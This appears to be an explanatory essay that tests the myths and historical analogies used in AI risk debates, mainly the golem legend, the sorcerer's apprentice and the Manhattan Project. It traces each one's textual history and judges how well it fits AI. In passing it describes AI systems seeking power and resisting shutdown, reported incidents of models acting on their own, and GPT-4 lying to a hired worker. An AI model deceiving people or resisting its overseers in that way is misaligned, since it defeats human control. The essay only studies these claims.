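# How accurate are the myths and historical analogies used in AI risk arguments?

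## What are the myths and analogies asked to prove, and how can they be checked?

People who debate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on old stories and past events. The stories include the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore; the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom and cannot stop it; and Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*. The events, mostly from the twentieth century, include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War; the nuclear arms control that followed; and the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). Some writers use these sources to raise alarm about AI, others to calm it, and others to recommend a policy. Literary scholars and historians have studied nearly all of these sources,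 so readers can check the versions used in AI debates against their findings.

### The stories in use

Many of these comparisons appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, likened AI to Pandora's box, and the Hungarian daily Népszava ran a column titled *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the Golem be stopped?", 2026). De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, drew on Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked on American public radio whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' lead. The Israeli science writer Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *America in a Test Tube 7*, had already looked for lessons in the 1976 dispute over recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

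The atomic bomb is the most common comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says it has "won out" over its rivals, and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Tallarita's *Why would anyone build it?* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), both from late 2026, are about the bomb's builders. *Frankenstein* appears more often in histories of the fear of AI, such as the one the historian Stephen Mihm wrote for the Taipei Times in 2023.

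| Story or event | Who uses it | For what conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Golem | Népszava | People may be unable to stop what they have made |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | De Backer | The danger lies in the people in charge, who will never feel obliged to use an off switch |
| Frankenstein | Mihm | Fear of rebellious creations is two centuries old, which puts today's fear in perspective |
| Pandora's box | Frampton | People should heed the warnings of AI's creators before it escapes |
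| Manhattan Project | The congressional commission | The United States should race to acquire advanced AI |
| Manhattan Project | Common Dreams | Scientists have influence, and so a moral duty |
| Manhattan Project | Tallarita | People will build a machine that they know to be dangerous |
| Nuclear arms control | Advocates of AI governance whom Gibbons describes | A treaty or an international agency could contain AI |
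| Recombinant DNA | Fountain | Rivals might manage to slow down together |
| Recombinant DNA | Blizovsky | Citizens can share in the oversight of research |

People use the Manhattan Project as a reason to race, as a reason for scientists to consult their consciences, and as grounds for predicting that conscience will not stop them. They can also use it to reassure. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that people who use such precedents usually pick ones that ended tolerably, such as the nuclear arms race, which was frightening but which the world came through. In an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), he applies this to the Trump White House, which has linked its "Genesis Mission" for AI to the Manhattan Project. On his reading, the link conveys both urgency and reassurance. An inaccurate story therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate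 the danger.

Myths and wartime projects are only a small part of the range of comparisons made with AI. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected 55 comparisons in *AI is Like…* (2023) and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk).

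### How an argument by analogy works

An analogy, as used here, is an argument that because two things are alike in some known respects, they are probably alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) breaks such an argument into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise lists known similarities between a familiar case, called the source, and the case under discussion, called the target. The second states a further fact about the source. The conclusion, which never follows with certainty, is that the same fact or a close counterpart also holds for the target. In AI risk arguments, the source is a story or an event, and the target is AI.

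One successful argument by analogy comes from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds whose chemical structure resembled morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also have morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

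Nineteenth-century physicists had less success with an analogy between light and sound. A glowing gas gives off light at separate frequencies, called spectral lines. Some physicists reasoned that atoms produce these lines as tuning forks produce notes, so they searched the lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Their picture of the atom was false, and quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

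The form of the two arguments does not distinguish them, and neither does counting similarities, because many similarities are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is the same length as" among line segments, but that is no reason to infer that equal line segments gather in flocks. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions, two of which matter for AI. The known similarities must be causally connected with the feature that the argument transfers, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential in the source.

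According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict as a general rule. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and, without knowing the causes, predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. But he ended the list by calling for an experiment to test the prediction. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will end civilisation and then revise the theory, so there is good reason to hold AI analogies to Hesse's standard even if Franklin's analogy did not meet it.

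### What people use analogies for

How much a factual error matters depends on how the speaker uses the analogy. Sometimes the analogy only illustrates a point argued on other grounds. For example, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people may not know until too late when to turn off a machine that works faster than they can follow, and then recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. His warning would still hold if he had gotten the fable wrong, because it depends on how fast machines and people are.

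Analogies can also suggest a hypothesis. Charles Darwin thought that the comparison with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough to justify testing the idea against a large body of facts. An error in the source does more harm here than in an illustration. Investigation will usually expose the error, but this can take years, as it did with the tuning-fork theory in physics. The encyclopedia also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when researchers construct data that fit it.

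The facts matter much more when someone offers a past event as evidence that something is possible or likely. Tallarita concludes that superintelligence, if feasible, will almost certainly be built, partly because the atomic scientists went ahead despite knowing how dangerous the bomb was. If they did not know, or went ahead for reasons that no AI developer shares, their example does not support the conclusion. One real case shows that something can happen, but showing that it usually happens takes a fair sample that includes cases where it did not. A myth cannot provide this evidence, even when retold perfectly. No golem ever ran amok, so the legend is evidence of what people have imagined and feared, not of how often creations escape control.

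The remaining use is to supply a policy to copy, as when campaigners propose an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the original policy failed, or worked because of a condition that AI lacks, there is little reason to expect the copy to work. Fountain's report describes the proposed AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which no company wants to slow down unless every company does. The geneticists are a model for solving that problem only if they faced a similar one.

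### Three tests

Each story or event in the later sections faces the same three tests.

A myth or analogy passes the test of source accuracy if the original text or event matches what the person using it claims. Accounts of recent events can fail this test as easily as accounts of old ones. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out robots, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), checked the experiment's transcripts and called Harari's version "wildly misleading". Checking a legend also requires knowing which version someone has in mind. *Skutečný příběh golema* ("The True Story of the Golem"), in the Czech magazine Reflex, describes the golem as newly topical because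 of AI, and adds that the legend originally had nothing to do with Prague or its famous Rabbi Löw.

An analogy has relevant similarity if its source and target share the features that caused the outcome in the source. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release a powerful model. The comparison supports worry about leaving a grave decision to one person. It is much less useful for working out how to prevent the harm, because a missile kills directly, whereas a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Tooze relays another difference: winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but halting the AI boom might. Anyone who cites the bomb as evidence that governments can stop a dangerous technology needs to account for this difference.

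An analogy's argumentative weight is how much the conclusion depends on it. The *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a collection on an online forum, gives a simple example: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes might; governments regulate cigarettes; so they should regulate AI. Without the cigarettes, the argument rests on the general principle that governments should regulate products that may do more harm than good. The analogy is unnecessary for a reader who accepts that principle, but it has a lot of weight for one who rejects it, because the argument then depends on whether AI is like tobacco in whatever way justifies regulating tobacco.

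### The dangers the stories stand for

A threat model is an account of how harm would come about: who or what causes it, by what steps, and why nobody stops it. The main ones in debates about AI are these:

- Misspecified objective: a machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers wanted.
- Deliberate takeover: an AI system seeks power over people and resists their attempts to stop it.
- Misuse by people: criminals, terrorists or governments use AI to do harm that they intend.
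- Racing between rivals: companies or states skip precautions because each fears that another will get ahead.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

A news report may contain several different warnings. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) covers fears that someone will use AI to create and spread a lethal disease and that AI systems will go rogue. It also reports a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Checking customers' identities might hinder someone trying to create a disease, but it would do nothing to stop the swarm.

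Different stories illustrate different dangers. An enchanted broom that keeps fetching water has no ambition to rule, so it suits an argument about a misspecified objective. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* decide that they are superior and kill off the humans, so they suit an argument about deliberate takeover. For gradual takeover, Mihm recounts that in 1863 Samuel Butler imagined people giving machines more power every day, until humans were to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. A speaker who picks the wrong story, or misremembers the right one, can leave an audience guarding against a different danger from the one the argument was about.

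### Should anyone argue this way?

Matthew Barnett, whom the *Analogy bank* cites on how analogies mislead, objects to most of the analogies used about AI risk. Barnett argues that people mistake them for arguments, and believe they have a credible model of how AI will behave when they have only a vivid picture. Choosing analogies selectively makes this worse. One popular comparison likens training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now and maul its owner later. Barnett asks why the animal should not be a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly manner can conceal danger, but it gives no reason to think that AI is like a chimpanzee in this respect. Barnett accepts analogies as explanations, and accepts comparison with a whole class of similar cases if someone has searched for all of them, not only the frightening ones. Otherwise Barnett wants direct arguments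 about AI systems.

Many defenders of analogy rank it as weak evidence, below a detailed model and below any class of precedents that both sides accept as fair. They argue that it is still evidence, and that there may be nothing better for systems that do not yet exist. Barnett's own expectation that AI will settle into society as a helpful participant extends present trends, and choosing which trends to extend also takes informal judgement. Defenders also think it legitimate to answer one analogy with another, as long as the two sides then examine which is closer in the respects that matter. A broader defence is that all thinking proceeds by comparison with familiar things, which may be true but does not make any particular comparison a guide to what will happen.

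Barnett seems right about selection, and the defenders seem right that some questions offer no firmer evidence, though there are now fewer such questions. According to Veiga, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in July 2026 that some of their models had succeeded in acting on their own. Those incidents are better evidence than any analogy to an animal about whether AI systems can step outside their instructions. History is still most of the evidence we have about how rival governments will behave under pressure, but reassuring and alarming precedents have to be held to the same standard. Someone who dismisses the reassuring ones because AI is unlike anything before it cannot then rely on the alarming ones.

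### What happens when officials use history

This matters in practice mainly if analogies affect decisions. Maas argues that they do so throughout the life of a technology, influencing what engineers try to build, which risks academics study, which risks reach the political agenda and how courts apply the law. The effect can be modest. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more support to measures like those used in public health than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority of both groups preferred law-and-order measures.

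The historian Ernest May studied real foreign policy decisions and concluded in his 1973 book *"Lessons" of the Past* that policymakers "ordinarily use history badly" (quoted in History News Network's *History and Military Policy*). He found that they tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, according to the website Farnam Street's summary of his work. The summary says that American leaders followed a policy of isolation that would have suited the First World War but failed to prevent the Second. It says they then met Soviet communism with a policy that might have prevented the Second World War.

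Officials often seem to choose a policy first and find a precedent afterwards, according to History & Policy (2016). If they always did, correcting the history would change nothing. But in *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to argue that analogies also shaped American decisions on Vietnam. Officials relied on them to define the situation, judge the stakes and the morality of acting, and estimate whether a course would succeed. Part of the evidence is a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself, quoted in *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021): "To give in = another Munich." Johnson meant the 1938 conference at which Britain yielded to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. Because the note was private, it is hard to dismiss as an attempt to persuade others. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam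 was not another Munich, but failed to convince him.

Khong concludes that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray, because the similarities hide the differences. The Vietnam War alone cannot show how often that happens, because the decision to fight it ended in disaster. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security journal, argues that officials would be worse off with no lessons from history, and that historians should help them use the past more precisely. May later wrote *Thinking in Time* with Richard Neustadt to improve the way officials use history.

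Khong's account of Munich also shows that checking facts can't settle a lesson that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The usual lesson is that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and avoided the war. Historians can establish what Chamberlain conceded in 1938, but nobody has proved what would have happened if he had refused. Claims that a treaty prevented a nuclear war, or that a conference prevented a laboratory disaster, have the same weakness.

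## Does the golem legend tell of a servant that escapes control?

In the version of the legend common in debates about AI, Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague makes a man of clay to protect the city's Jews. The golem runs amok, and Loew stops it by erasing a letter on its forehead. Loew, known as the Maharal, was a real scholar who died in 1609, but the story about him came much later. Nobody combined all of these elements before the twentieth century. The erased letter comes from a tale about another rabbi in another town, the earliest known account of the rampage in Prague dates from 1834, and the golem became a protector only in 1909.

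### A man who could not speak

The oldest story takes up a few lines of the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and lore (Sanhedrin 65b). In the translation in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that a fellow sage made the man and tells him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis study a book of creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it. Neither creature threatens anyone. The passage is about how far human power extends. Rava claims that righteous people could create a world, but according to *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (Ambrus, 2020), his own man is incomplete because sin separates even the pious from God.

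The Talmud does not call this man a golem. The word occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it probably means something unformed. Gershom Scholem, the historian who founded the modern study of Jewish mysticism, traced its later meaning to Jewish pietists in Germany in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. His encyclopedia entry, reprinted as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, describes how they read the Sefer Yetzirah ("Book of Creation") as a set of instructions. This ancient work is about how God made the world from the letters of the Hebrew alphabet. The mystics shaped a figure from virgin soil and walked around it, reciting combinations of letters with the name of God, until it came to life. They ended its life by walking the other way and reciting the letters in reverse.

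These golems did no work, so they could not fail at it or refuse it. The danger was in the ritual. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the recipes include warnings that even small errors can have grave consequences, and Ambrus notes that the procedure could physically harm the people performing it. Judah ben Barzillai, an early twelfth-century commentator, described a milder penalty, in which the sages forgot everything they had learned when they wanted to eat their calf.

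The erased letter also had a religious meaning before it became an emergency stop. *Emet* is Hebrew for "truth", and without its first letter, aleph, it becomes *met*, "dead". Ambrus traces the wordplay to an early thirteenth-century text, where it refers to God. The golem in that text can speak, and it warns its makers that people who create a man may come to take God's place, as if God were dead. It also suggests that they destroy it, which is close to the opposite of a machine resisting being switched off.

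Scholars disagree about what the medieval mystics thought they were doing. Scholem held that the rite produced an ecstatic experience and that the golem came to life only symbolically. Moshe Idel, who re-examined the manuscripts, writes in the introduction to *Golem*, the Spanish edition of his book published by Siruela, that Scholem considered the magical use of the Sefer Yetzirah a late development, perhaps of the thirteenth century. Idel thinks the German recipes point to older traditions, and notes that similar descriptions in Arabic magic predate them. He also reports that Scholem thought the idea of a dangerous golem was late, possibly from the seventeenth century, though already implicit in the work of the sixteenth-century kabbalist Moses Cordovero.

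### The golem that grew too tall

The golem became a servant in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The best-known early owner of a golem was Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland who died in 1583. A Polish kabbalist writing between 1630 and 1660 reported that Elijah's golem had long done hard work for him, and mentioned no danger.

The danger appears in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, which the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. Arnold wrote that Polish Jews made clay servants to do housework. Each had *emet* written on its forehead, could understand orders but not speak, and was not allowed to leave the house. It started out very small but grew every day until it was bigger than everyone in the household. Its owners, afraid of its strength, then erased the first letter, aleph, and it collapsed into clay. Elijah let his grow until he could no longer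 reach its forehead, so he told it to take off his boots and erased the letter when it bent down. The clay fell and crushed him.

This golem never disobeys, and it even bends down to remove the boots. Elijah dies because he kept a useful servant active for too long and then deactivated it while sitting beneath it. Scholem attributed the golem's growth to elemental powers in the earth used to make it.

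In the eighteenth century Rabbi Jacob Emden, a descendant of Elijah, told a version in which the golem only slaps its maker, as Gelbin (2021) points out in *The Golem*. Arnold, who told the fatal version, was a Christian, and Christians had been using golems against Jews for decades. In 1614 Samuel Brenz, a Jewish convert to Christianity, accused Jews of making golems by sorcery. Zalman Zvi Aufhausen replied in 1615 that Jews had lost the ability after Talmudic times and that their golems were now born from their mothers' bodies, apparently a joke, since "golem" can also mean a fool. A century later the Christian orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt retold the story of Elijah as an example of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies".

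Jacob Grimm republished Arnold's tale in 1808 in a journal of the German Romantics. Four years later Achim von Arnim, whose dining club excluded Jews and even the children of converts, wrote a novella about a deceitful female golem that takes after her greedy Jewish maker. Gelbin argues that the modern legend grew at least partly out of such accounts, which Jewish authors then tried to reclaim. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, goes further and calls the golem's history "rather modern and Christian". That seems too strong for the Chelm story, since a Jewish writer recorded Elijah's servant before Arnold did, and Emden may have learned of it from his family. But Arnold's is the oldest surviving account in which a golem endangers people.

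### How the story moved to Prague

Loew wrote a great deal but never mentioned making a golem. Neither did his contemporaries, his epitaph or a biography published in 1745, according to Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*. The omission is more telling in two later sources that discuss golems. In a 1780 sermon, Yedidiah Weil, a Talmudist born in Prague, listed famous golems to prove that they had existed until recently. He included Elijah's and one made by Avigdor Kara, an earlier Prague rabbi, but none by Loew. In 1784 Saul Berlin recounted a miracle in which Loew brought a castle down from heaven, but his example of a golem was one made by a Rabbi Naftali.

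Scholem thought that the story, first told about Elijah, became attached to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. The historian Hillel Kieval, in a 1997 article on the legend as an invented tradition, dated the first printed reference to Loew's golem to 1841. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, found an earlier one in Berthold Auerbach's 1837 novel about Spinoza. An anonymous blogger then found a notice from November 1836 and published it in *An earlier written source for the Golem of the Maharal from 1836* (2009).

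In *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), the same blogger reported a source two years older. It is a footnote in Seligmann Kohn's comic novel of Jewish life, *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, whose title page is dated 1834. A reader objected that a review from September of that year does not mention the golem, so Kohn might have added the footnote in a later edition. But a reviewer could easily have skipped a footnote, and *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the Prague golem and two other legends about Loew to the 1834 novel.

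These dates are for printed accounts. Leiman thinks people probably told the story earlier, since the first printed accounts refer to an oral tradition. In one anecdote, Ezekiel Landau, a rabbi who died in 1793, wanted to see the golem's remains in the attic of Prague's Old-New Synagogue, but nobody recorded the anecdote until the mid-nineteenth century. Given what Weil and Berlin left out, the story seems more likely to have begun at the very end of the eighteenth century or the beginning of the nineteenth than in the earlier decades Scholem proposed.

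Kohn's golem is very different from Elijah's. In the translation on a bookseller's page for *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, Loew brings it to life by putting a different talisman in its mouth each evening. One Friday he goes to the synagogue and forgets to replace the weekday talisman with the Sabbath one. When the golem hears the psalm that opens the Sabbath, it believes that "his master's forgetfulness had relieved him of all subservience". It makes such an uproar that the building shakes, and it would have destroyed the city if Loew had not stopped it. He tells the congregation to stop singing, so that the Sabbath has not officially begun, and fetches the right talisman. The golem then recognises its master's superior strength and comes to its senses. Loew erases no letter and, in this version, does not destroy the golem. Kohn gives this incident as the reason the synagogue still recited the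 psalm twice.

Other writers reworked the story over the next thirteen years. *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) traces it from a tale told of various rabbis and towns, through versions like Grimm's with hardly any setting, to the one Leopold Weisel published in 1847, which became the standard. In Weisel's version, Loew is a skilled mechanic whose golem is an automaton, and Loew comes to no harm. In the common form of the Prague tale, Loew turns the golem back into clay after its rampage. Gurley, interviewed for the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, thinks the early tales express a community's worry about what happens when one person has too much power and commits a forbidden act, a reading that makes the rabbi as much of a danger as his servant.

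### Rosenberg's manuscript

The golem as protector came from Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who published *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal of Prague with the Golem* in 1909. Until then golems had done only domestic chores, according to Leviant (2008), in *Golem Revival*. Rosenberg's golem defends Prague's Jews against the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. The accusation was topical because of a notorious case in the region a decade earlier. Leiman knows of no evidence that the real Loew ever averted a blood libel.

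Rosenberg claimed that Loew's son-in-law had written the book and that the manuscript came from the Royal Library in Metz, which did not exist. In the book, Loew meets Rudolf II as emperor in 1573, three years before Rudolf's predecessor died; they actually met in 1592. Loew also debates a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, whom Leiman could not find in any list of cardinals. In 1913, Rosenberg cited the same library as the source of a sequel, in which Loew travels to London to recover stolen jewels. He took most of the sequel's plot, including the names of the main characters, from a story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

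Leiman does not think this makes Rosenberg a fraud. A biography printed for his seventieth-birthday celebration, almost certainly with his help, lists the golem book as folk literature, separately from his religious works. Leviant adds that Rosenberg had reason to hide his authorship because his community considered fiction frivolous, and that a book attributed to Loew's son-in-law was easier to sell. Still, many readers took Rosenberg's book for history. Mosaic's *The Eccentric Canadian Rabbi Who Popularized the Golem Legend* (2022) makes the opposite mistake, suggesting that the link between Loew and the golem began with Rosenberg, when it predates his book by at least 75 years.

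Rosenberg's golem never kills anyone. Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film *The Golem: How He Came into the World* introduced a mass audience to a golem that is both protector and rampaging monster. Gelbin traces the film's plot mostly to Chaim Bloch, who had plagiarised Rosenberg. Someone who cites the legend as a centuries-old Jewish warning about technology may be remembering Wegener's film.

### Growth, obedience and rebellion

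Retellings often merge three dangers that call for different precautions. Elijah's golem illustrates one of them, uncontrolled growth. It wants nothing, and its owner could have saved himself by acting earlier. Anyone applying the story to AI would have to argue that systems become harder to shut down as they become more powerful, and that their owners will delay shutting them down because they are useful.

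The second danger is literal obedience, in which a servant does exactly what it was told and causes a disaster. This story is the closest to a misspecified objective, but it has little to do with the accounts by Arnold, Grimm and Kohn. Rosenberg does include a comic episode in which the rabbi's wife has the golem fill the water barrels and it floods the house because nobody tells it to stop. He may have taken this from Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Jewish writers in the 1840s suggested that the golem had inspired the poem, but Gelbin notes that the poem was also an obvious model for later embellishments of the golem legend.

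Ambrus argues that the golem malfunctions but never revolts, because it has no intentions of its own. That fits Arnold's letter, but not Kohn's footnote, where the golem has beliefs about its rights and acts on them. Its revolt is limited, though. Kohn's golem thinks the Sabbath has released it from work, as it does everyone else, and it submits as soon as Loew reasserts his authority. Unlike the robots of *R.U.R.*, it has no plan to rule anyone, although Čapek called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production".

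### Wiener's book and Scholem's computer

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, put the golem in the title of his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* but used very little of the legend. Ambrus finds no more than two mentions of the golem in the text. Loew appears mainly as a sorcerer, a predecessor of the engineers who build modern machines, and Wiener is interested in magic as the misuse of great power. He compares the suspicion people once felt towards sorcery with the suspicion many felt towards cybernetics. He does not infer from anything the golem did that machines will escape control, and none of his arguments depend on the golem.

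Scholem returned to the comparison a year later, less solemnly. The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot had built a successor to WEIZAC, Israel's first computer, and Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph. The institute's Chaim Pekeris agreed, provided that Scholem came and explained it. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he did so on 17 June 1965. Scholem said that the old golem worked by combining twenty-two letters and the new one needed only zero and one, which would have pleased the kabbalists. He also said that computers would shrink, whereas the golem of Prague had grown. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, while the new one seemed able, in some ways, to learn and improve itself. He then complained that the institute had never funded his proposed department of demonology, and told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and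 don't destroy the world".

That last line ends a joke in a speech that praised the machine, though people sometimes quote it as a prophecy. Scholem's remark about learning still identifies a real difference between golems and computers. Elijah's golem got bigger every day but never learned anything, so the legend is a poorer guide to a system that changes what it can do.

### The golem and the dybbuk as models for AI

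Some Jewish writers now use the tradition to think about AI without relying on the rampage. When the Israeli Patent Office had to decide whether a machine called DABUS could be an inventor, it asked the Justice Ministry's Jewish law division for an opinion. The division compared AI to fruits, pigeons, honey and servants, among other things, and concluded that an AI's inventions belong to its creator. Rosen, in *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, finds legend more helpful than property law. Rosen takes the golem as a model of power that people should use for good and keep within limits, and pairs it with the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses a human body.

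The psychologist Yoram Bilu, whom Rosen cites, studied recorded exorcisms and saw the dybbuk as a way for people to voice desires that their community forbade. The exorcism then reinforced the community's rules. As an analogy for AI, the dybbuk is about what people put into a system. A chatbot trained on human writing may repeat human cruelty or prejudice without any ambition of its own, and erasing a letter would not help, because the trouble comes from its users and makers. The dybbuk is therefore a better analogy for bias and manipulation than for a takeover.

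Rosen portrays the golem as too well behaved. Rosen calls the Loew story apocryphal but still attributes the protector golem to medieval and early modern Jews who longed for a saviour, although that figure dates from 1909. Rosen also says that the golem was never to harm innocents or raise its hand in anger, which does not fit Arnold's and Kohn's golems. This error makes the legend seem more reassuring, just as the merged story of the rampage makes it seem more alarming.

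Rabbis have also debated whether a golem could count towards the ten people required for communal prayer. In the eighteenth century Zevi Ashkenazi and his son Jacob Emden ruled that it could not. Emden argued that a golem cannot speak and so has no intelligence. In the late nineteenth century Gershon Hanokh Leiner replied that a flawless maker could create a fully human golem, since Adam was not born of a mother either. Language models speak fluently, so they would pass the test that Rava's man failed, and Emden's argument would not show that they lack intelligence.

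### How the analogy does on the three tests

People have told stories of golems that endanger their makers since at least 1674, and since the 1830s they have told of one that runs wild in Prague. It would be wrong to attribute such stories to the Talmud or the medieval rites. The usual version is not an accurate account of sixteenth-century Prague or an accurate summary of any single early text.

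How closely the legend resembles AI risk depends on the version. Elijah's story contains a real point about shutdown, since his method works only while the golem is small enough to reach. But the golem grows because of powers in the earth, which no computer has, so the story cannot show that AI will outgrow its controls. Kohn's golem runs wild because its owner forgot a routine precaution. That resembles an ordinary industrial accident and is weak support for a prediction that AI systems will seek power.

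The legend adds almost nothing to arguments about AI risk. The story of Elijah's boots illustrates well what it means to wait too long to shut something down, but it isn't evidence that anyone will wait too long with AI.

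## Do the sorcerer's apprentice and the wish stories describe a machine that obeys too literally?

Like Rosenberg's golem, the broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" floods the house. Writers on AI disagree about what goes wrong. Florez (2026), in *Cómo el poema de la escoba obediente de Goethe de 1797 predijo*, calls the broom obedient and says Goethe predicted today's difficulty in controlling AI. Stephen Mihm, in the Taipei Times, lists the tale among stories about artificial helpers that rebel. In the oldest known version, the servant ignores a plain order to stop but has no aims of its own, so neither description fits.

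### From Lucian's pestle to Disney's broom

That version is a traveller's tale in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus* ("The Lover of Lies, or the Doubter"), a satire from the second century AD that A. M. Harmon translated in 1921. An old man named Eucrates recalls travelling in Egypt with Pancrates, a magician who had supposedly spent twenty-three years underground learning magic from the goddess Isis. Whenever they stopped, Pancrates put clothes on a broom, a pestle or the bar of a door and said a spell that made it fetch water, buy food and cook. A second spell turned it back into wood.

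Eucrates hid in the dark and overheard the first spell, which was only three syllables long. The next day he tried the spell on the pestle and told it to carry water. When the jar was full he said, "Stop! don't carry any more water: be a pestle again!" The pestle kept pouring until it had flooded the house. Eucrates cut the pestle in two with an axe, and then both halves carried water. Pancrates came back, turned them back into wood and left without warning.

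Eucrates couldn't stop the pestle because he didn't know the second spell, and ordinary words had no effect. The order to carry water was not the problem, since Pancrates's servants fetched water at every stop without flooding anything. The pestle could also shop and cook, so it was not too stupid to understand.

Eucrates tells the story as the truth, but Lucian is making fun of him. When another guest asks whether he can still do the trick, Eucrates says he can do only half of it, because he can start a water-carrier but not stop one. Tychiades, the sceptic in the group, asks the old men to give up such "buncombe", at least while Eucrates's sons are listening. Lucian presented the tale as an example of a lie, so it is a poor choice for people who want to cite ancient wisdom about technology.

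Goethe's 1797 poem turns the pestle into a broom and the travelling companion into an apprentice, who wants water for a bath. This apprentice once knew the stopping word but has forgotten it. He curses the broom for not listening, splits it with an axe, which makes two brooms, and calls for his master, who sends them back to their corner with a few words. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) sets the story to an orchestral piece that Paul Dukas based on the poem. Mickey Mouse borrows the sorcerer's hat, puts a broom to work and falls asleep. He later chops up the broom, but the splinters grow into an army of brooms, and he is searching a book of spells when the sorcerer returns.

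In every version, someone can start the servant but not stop it, attacking it with an axe makes things worse, and the master ends the flood almost at once. The practical lesson is that operators should not start a machine before they know how to turn it off. De Backer once worried that the spirits would turn on the people who summoned them, but now blames the apprentice instead of the brooms. That reading is much closer to Lucian's story than Mihm's account of a rebellion is.

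### Midas and the monkey's paw

King Midas is a better example of literal obedience. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas a wish for looking after Bacchus's companion Silenus, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus is sorry that Midas did not choose better but grants the wish exactly as Midas made it, so even his bread and wine turn to gold. Midas begs for mercy, and Bacchus tells him to wash in the river Pactolus, which takes the power away. Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold in an 1851 version for children, and his Midas gets her back.

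The god who grants Midas's wish understands what he is asking for. Aristotle, who lived three centuries before Ovid, mentions Midas in the *Politics* while discussing money, and remarks how odd it is to call something wealth if a man can have plenty of it and starve. On that reading, Midas's mistake was to want the wrong thing, and more careful wording would not have helped. Anyone who uses the story to warn of an irreversible disaster also has to leave out Ovid's ending, in which Midas can take back his wish.

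In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a sergeant major brings home from India a charm that grants three wishes to each of three people. A friend takes it and wishes for £200. The money arrives as a payment from the factory where his son has just died in the machinery. The father's second wish brings the son back to the door, and his third sends him away. Jacobs states the moral near the beginning, when the sergeant major explains that a holy man put a spell on the paw to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it will be sorry.

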